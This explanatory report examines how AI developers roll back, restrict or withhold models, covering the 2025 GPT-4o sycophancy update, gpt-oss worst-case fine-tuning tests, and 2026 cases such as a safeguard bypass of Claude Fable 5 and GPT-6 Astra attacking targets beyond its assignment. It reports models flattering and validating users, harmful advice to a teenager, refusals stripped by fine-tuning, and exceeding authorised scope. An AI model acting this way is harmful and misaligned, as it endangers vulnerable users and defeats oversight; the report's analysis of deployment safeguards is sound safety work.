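OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls, so it can replace the underlying model for every user in about a day. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

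OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

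### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can exploit such quirks in the people rating it to make its answers look better without improving them.

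Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.71 overall and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the honest answer. If ratings make up more than 40%, training favours the flattering one. The same happens if the weight stays at 30% but another change makes the flattery more appealing and raises its user rating to 1, because its total is then 0.72.

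The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Four checks before release

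OpenAI checked a new version in four ways. The last was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff's impressions after talking to the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
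| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users could do harm with it, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the rival developer Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have measured sycophancy before releasing the update.

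Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. By OpenAI's own account, the warning was less specific, as testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style.

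OpenAI relied on the good trial results despite its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake in the episode. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked versions that turned out to be harmless.

Even a vague warning from testers should still have counted, because a good trial result was not evidence against sycophancy. Suppose that one version in ten is badly sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the others. A version that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of being sycophantic. If users like 90% of sycophantic versions but only 60% of sound ones, a good trial result raises that chance to 33%. Choosing the most popular of several versions makes the problem worse, because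 flattery may be the reason for its popularity.

OpenAI could roll back the update, which was a reason to release it early. But it expected users to find the update fairly subtle, so it would probably have lost little by waiting a few days for a direct test. Nine days before the release, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that OpenAI would also stop assessing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. That change concerned propaganda and elections, so it probably made no difference to the GPT-4o update.

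### When a quick measure points the wrong way

User ratings and daily return rates are short-run proxies, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial. In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys praise in one conversation may distrust it after a month, or may come to rely on it.

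Google measured a similar problem with advertising. Showing more ads on a page of search results brings more clicks at first, but people who see poor ads learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the effect of this learning from the immediate effect. Running an ordinary A/B test for months was not enough, because seasons and changes to the search engine altered the immediate effect by more than the size of the learning effect.

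They solved this by showing both groups the same ads once the test had ended. Any remaining difference in clicking then had to come from what the groups had seen before. But this gave no results until the end, often months later.

To track the learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second group that also saw the new ads, but they drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old ones. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, so if the long-standing group clicked less, the cause was its longer exposure. Google identified people by cookies, small files stored in a browser, so the difference could in principle have come from peculiarities of browsers that keep their cookies for a long time. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the size of the effect, which such a bias would not explain.

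Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If a change raises clicks immediately by a fraction $g$, and learning eventually removes a fraction $L$ of them, the number of clicks after $t$ days, relative to the old system, is

$$(1+g)\left(1 - L\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets how slowly people learn. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 10% at once, learning eventually removes 15%, and $\tau$ is 60 days. After two weeks, clicks are still 6.6% above the old level. They fall below it after about eight weeks and end up 6.5% lower. A company that ran the usual two-week test would add the ads and lose clicks in the long run.

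Google's studies usually lasted about three months each. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, including the relevance of an ad and the quality of the page it leads to. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, suggests that other sites could also show fewer ads without long-term harm to their business.

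Most quick tests do not mislead in this way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

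The exceptions include changes to content quality, which OpenAI also changed. When Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, the time people spent watching had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

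Usage can also rise because a product has become worse. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), the heaviest ad load raised revenue per user by 43% and searches per user by 3.3%, but fewer people remained active and fewer ads led to the result the advertiser wanted. Bing users who were given worse results also searched more to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often.

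The companies in these examples could find their mistakes by waiting, because dissatisfied users eventually left. Waiting would work less well for a chatbot that makes people dependent on it, since those people keep coming back. A six-month trial that counted returning users might have made HH look even better. OpenAI would have had to measure users' well-being directly to detect dependence.

### What OpenAI changed

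After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and publish the known limitations of each update.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, shows some of these changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on messages designed to bring out sycophancy, where lower is better. The main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

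OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that the short-term improvement is large but warns that targeting one unwanted behaviour could make that behaviour harder for users to notice. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and testing, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to be sycophantic in ways the method misses.

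Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65 to 80%. In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates how often the model would break its rules in real use, but warns that such estimates are imperfect because real conversations vary and change over time.

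These documents are good evidence that OpenAI now tests for the fault it missed. They do not show whether doubts raised by testers can now stop the release of a popular version, because OpenAI has not described a case where they did. The company was still under commercial pressure in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that it faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the safer model. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

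### What the rollback could not undo

The rollback removed only the most obvious part of the problem. OpenAI made a version from late March, known internally as GG, the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and described it as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

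Users noticed the flattery within two days, but harm to their mental health took longer to become apparent. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it could not tell how common these cases were. Some staff had worried about the risk for years. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm had been foreseen.

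By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that people in crisis were using the chatbot, but not how many of the crises it caused or which version was responsible.

By then, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical information about suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the HH update, so his case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

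After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. It also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people. People with these conditions also use chatbots for ordinary reasons, so the figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. OpenAI has no comparable count from before the spring updates, so the figures also cannot show whether those updates made matters worse. They may understate the number of people at risk. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5 to 15% of the population, may be especially vulnerable to constant validation.

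Rare effects are hard to detect in a small trial. If an update doubled the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%, OpenAI would need about 34,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. It would also have to run the trial long enough for the signs to develop.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied ChatGPT's emotional effects in late 2024, using survey answers from more than 4,000 users and a month-long experiment with 981 people. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but lonely or distressed people may also have chosen to use it more. Either way, the result was a reason to doubt that more frequent use meant a better product.

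### Removing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, recounts that many users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Some said they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

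On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to change how they worked. It had since made newer models friendlier and given users more control over their tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but most users had no access to it, so the share among subscribers was higher. If one user in 20 subscribed, it would have been 2%.

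Some of the remaining users tried to build their own versions before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also kept it available to software developers who pay to connect their own programs to its models.

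When users are attached to a product, withdrawing it is expensive even if it is technically easy, and the expense can discourage a company from acting. In the earlier worked example, leaving a defective product on sale does further harm worth 300 and earns the seller 10. A seller that bears a fifth of the harm therefore loses 50. If withdrawing the product would upset customers enough to cost the seller more than 50, the seller leaves it on sale, even though everyone together loses 290. The cost of withdrawal is also likely to grow with time, as people build habits around the product. The HH update lasted only a few days, while GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024.

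### Corrections short of shutdown

A company that hosts its model has many options besides leaving it alone or switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out five kinds of correction for catastrophic misuse, most of which could also apply to a chatbot that flatters vulnerable people.

| Correction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | Possible use against sycophancy |
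|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some people, or keep access only for approved ones | Give teenagers a more restricted model |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests in a given time | Limit very long daily use |
| Limit features | Filter answers, or reset a session after a number of exchanges | Switch off memory, or end long conversations |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Forbid companion apps built on the model |
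| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Return to an older version or retire the model |

Resetting long conversations would address the weakness that OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit, but it could cut off someone in the middle of a crisis. Limits on users or features affect fewer people than a shutdown, so a company can impose them on weaker evidence. OpenAI could change the system prompt even faster, and did so on the Sunday night. But OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does, so the change could only reduce the problem until the rollback.

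O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that withdrawal would become harder as people came to depend on a model. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, before others had built much on either. A company that withdraws a widely used model may break its customers' applications and lose those customers to less cautious competitors. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that companies agree with customers in advance that access may be restricted, decide what evidence will trigger each correction, and prepare a fallback.

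All these corrections require the developer to keep control of the model. They are largely unenforceable once anyone can download and run a copy.

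## AI models released as downloadable weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they determine how the model answers. A model is called *open-weight* when its developer publishes these numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model and run it without an account. Users can also keep their requests private and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data.

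A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, produced the framework with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and publishes weights itself.

### What the developer gives up

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because it hosted the model, but a developer that has published weights cannot replace or recall the copies, or see how people use them. A company that hosts a model can search requests for signs of abuse and close the accounts responsible. The publisher of an open model learns of misuse only if a victim, a researcher or the police discovers it, so its monitoring data may never mature.

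Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid this training. One skilled team can remove the refusals and post the altered model for people who couldn't alter it themselves. Some responses remain possible after publication.

| Response | Who can act | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a better successor | The developer | Users may keep the old version |
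| Remove the model and altered versions from download sites | Hosting platforms | Existing copies still work, and people can repost them |
| Trace copies through hidden marks in the weights | Developers and researchers | Determined users can remove the marks |
| Study abuse of similar hosted models | Companies that host them | Reveals likely kinds of misuse, but not who is misusing the weights |
| Strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for DNA | Governments and companies | Takes time, and may miss unexpected attacks |

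A successor model, like a software patch, fixes a fault only for users who want it fixed. Someone who uses the old model to write malware has good reason to keep it.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, gradually in 2019 so that it could learn about misuse along the way. It published four versions over nine months, from one with 124 million weights in February to one with 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was increasing the model's ability in stages rather than the number of users.

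*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the pauses between GPT-2 releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August 2019, it said that malicious use of that version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to publish the largest one.

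Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. However, the increase from the 355-million version to the largest was 0.84 points, more than four times as large.

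OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, although it had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse did not mean that it was harmless.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest GPT-2 model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. If the detector also flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from GPT-2, only about 16% of the flagged texts would be GPT-2's.

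The nine months therefore produced useful measurements of the model but only weak evidence of how people used it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

### Hosted first, weights later

A developer can learn more about how people use a model by first offering it on its own servers. Stability AI planned to do this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which generates images. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. If signs of a fault took 60 days on average to appear, with the same kind of curve as in the loan example, only about 18% of them would have appeared by then. The leak also meant the company could no longer decide whether and when to release the weights,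 so the usefulness of a preview depends on how well the developer secures them.

Some developers leave no such interval. Mistral AI openly released Mistral Large 3, its most capable model at the time, on the same day it announced the model in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more slowly in 2026, citing the danger that people could use the model's abilities for harm as well as good. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its servers, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This example shows that a company can release a model in this order. Tse and colleagues do not say how long each stage lasted or what the partners found, so it is unclear how much Z.AI learned from the process.

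In the earlier worked example, previewing a model for one period before publishing its weights is worth as much as a release the seller can withdraw, if hosted use earns as much as open use and the preview reveals every defect. If the preview reveals only half of defects, the value falls from 16 to 1.5.

A preview is good at revealing both the faults that ordinary users run into and attempts to trick the model into answering dangerous requests. But most preview users cannot alter the weights, so their behaviour shows little about what a hostile user could do by fine-tuning the model, and the developer has to test that itself.

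### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger runs on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI therefore tested, before release, whether it could make the larger model dangerous by fine-tuning it.

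Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, a model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI asked whether a hostile user could raise gpt-oss to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

For the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled team with good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

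In biology, the altered model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model.

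The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker on a live network might be noticed long before making that many attempts, but someone searching downloaded code for flaws could keep trying unnoticed.

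OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. However, a failed attempt to make a model dangerous shows only what one team could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and further large-scale training on dangerous material might have achieved more. The weights will also remain available, so anyone who develops a better method than those of August 2025 can apply it to the same file.

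OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned by filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of several kinds of biological data. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving. Tse and colleagues still consider filtering one of the most durable defences, because fine-tuning cannot reactivate an ability the model never acquired. Their view is compatible with the gpt-oss result if the remaining biological data was enough to learn from. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

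### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test built from procedures not available online. It declined to run the model in a more elaborate way on every test, because it expected little gain.

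METR (2025) says its review was narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. The review also left out actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered model compared with o3, but not how close the altered model came to the threshold for High.

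METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft but says its conclusions did not change. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

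### A higher bar or only the added risk

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should apply stricter limits to open-weight models than to hosted models of equal ability. A company that hosts a model can tolerate some danger because it can screen users and stop abuse, but it loses those protections when it publishes the weights. They would allow publication if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and suspend publication if the model crosses a red line, such as a severe biological threat. For models between these limits, they recommend options such as staged access, vetted users, or hosting the model while the developer decides. They leave the exact limits to overall judgement, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

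The opposing argument is that releasing an open model gives attackers little extra help if an equally capable one is already available. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning, and its case grew stronger during testing. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1-0528, but two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before the tests were finished. OpenAI found them competitive in biology with the version of gpt-oss it had fine-tuned for harm. It had not fine-tuned these rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

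Judging each release only by what it adds can let the total risk rise without limit. Suppose open models become unacceptably dangerous at a score of 80, and the best one available scores 60. If each developer may exceed the current best by 3 points, seven releases raise the score to 81, and every one passes the test. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

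The added-risk argument also requires counting benefits in the same way as harms. Suppose a model would do 12 units of harm and 10 units of good a year, and a competitor will publish an equivalent in six months regardless. Publishing now adds only 6 units of harm, but it also adds only 5 units of good. Society still loses, but the developer may gain customers who would have gone to the competitor. The argument is more convincing when a new model offers something existing ones lack, such as running on cheap hardware, without adding a comparable danger.

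Publishing a model's weights has benefits that a hosted model cannot fully provide. Outside researchers can examine the weights for flaws and check the developer's claims, although a developer could also give vetted researchers access without publishing. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers needs its own copy of the model, as do many programmers adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect. Permanence can also be an advantage, because anyone who has downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss can keep it, whereas OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from people who relied on it.

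The risk that an open model adds also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so by its August results even a fine-tuned gpt-oss was at least three and a half months behind closed models in biology. In July, OpenAI had also begun treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology. These comparisons come from one company's tests in one summer, and the gap varies with the task and over time.

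While closed models remain ahead of open ones, abuse of them can give some warning of what open models will make possible. If abuse took a year on average to come to light, about 28% of it would surface during a four-month lead. But a closed model's safeguards may block abuse that an open model would allow, so its clean record is only weak evidence that releasing the weights of an equally capable model would be safe.

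## Advanced AI models held back, limited or suspended in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used their control over hosted models to restrict or withhold several, mainly because the newest models had become good enough at finding software flaws to help criminals. Anthropic kept one model from the public and suspended another after a government order. OpenAI shelved a model after internal tests, and in November Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model.

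### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, an initiative for large companies and federal agencies that want help defending critical infrastructure, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

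Anthropic staged this release, choosing the first users for their ability to repair software. These partners could search their own programs for flaws and fix them before attackers had a comparable model. In the earlier patching example, issuing and installing a patch took 14 weeks on average. A four-month head start would therefore leave about three weeks to find the flaw, though customers who were slow to install the patch would still be unprotected when the head start ended.

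The partners' work could show Anthropic how well the model performed on real systems, but it gave little evidence about misuse, because a bank's security team has no reason to try what a criminal would try. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a programmer, says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic could cut off such a group as long as the weights stayed on its own servers.

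In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that by holding Mythos back from February to June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" over competitors. Outsiders cannot check how long that lead was, and Amodei had reason to stress the sacrifice. The four-month delay could not be undone, although Anthropic could widen or end the partners' access at any time.

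### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), it uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, but adds layers that block or redirect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The case for releasing it therefore depended on those layers.

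Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 17:21 Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. It did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports that the researchers got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic did not deny this, but it disputed that the bypass made anyone more dangerous. In a statement reproduced in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), the company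 called the flaws minor and already known. It later said that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws and reproduce the same demonstration.

This is the added-risk argument that OpenAI used for its open-weight models, and here Anthropic had at least run the comparison. But the demonstration involved simple flaws, which many models can find, so it was weak evidence of what the bypass would have allowed on harder flaws, where Fable 5's advantage would matter most. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

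Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass was the wrong standard, because applying it across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic is probably right about permanent recalls, since researchers keep finding ways around models' safeguards. But a suspension of a few weeks needs less evidence, because the company can turn a hosted model back on as easily as off.

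The underlying model was essentially the same when it returned. Lacsina writes in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that Anthropic had added a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests for attempts to find or exploit software flaws and passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested and endorsed the classifier. Anthropic also made security commitments to the department, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and offered rewards to outsiders who report new bypasses. The government let selected US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 came back the next day.

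Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. The figure doesn't cover other techniques. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be much lower, because Anthropic can notice repeated attempts and close the account. The classifier also stops some programmers from getting Fable 5's help with legitimate work.

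Customers' open sessions ended in errors, and programs that relied on Fable 5 stopped working until their developers switched to another model. The disruption would probably have been worse if customers had used the model for three months instead of three days. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best public model, while its older models remained available. The suspension could not undo what users had already done with Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

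### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

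Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model without those limits. The first organisations had exclusive access only briefly, but OpenAI can keep the most dangerous abilities from most users for as long as it likes.

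A few days of early use can reveal a fault that appears quickly, as the CrowdStrike case showed, but this is less useful for a model that misbehaves only in rare situations. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The fault did not take weeks to develop, since one that common has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. The public learned of it late because publication took time.

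The same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence that an unfavourable test can now stop a release, because OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. However, the GPT-6.1 tests measured the fault directly, while the GPT-4o testers had reported only a vague impression.

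Cancelling GPT-6.1 before release was much simpler than withdrawing GPT-4o, because no customers depended on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also lost less than it would have by abandoning a whole line of products. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found that model more intelligent but less useful in many ways. If it replaced the release planned for October, OpenAI lost about two months at most. The newer version number alone does not show that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

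### Three measures that Anthropic disclosed in November

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several steps to slow Anthropic down. Three of them restrict different things, although news headlines often described the steps as a single "pause".

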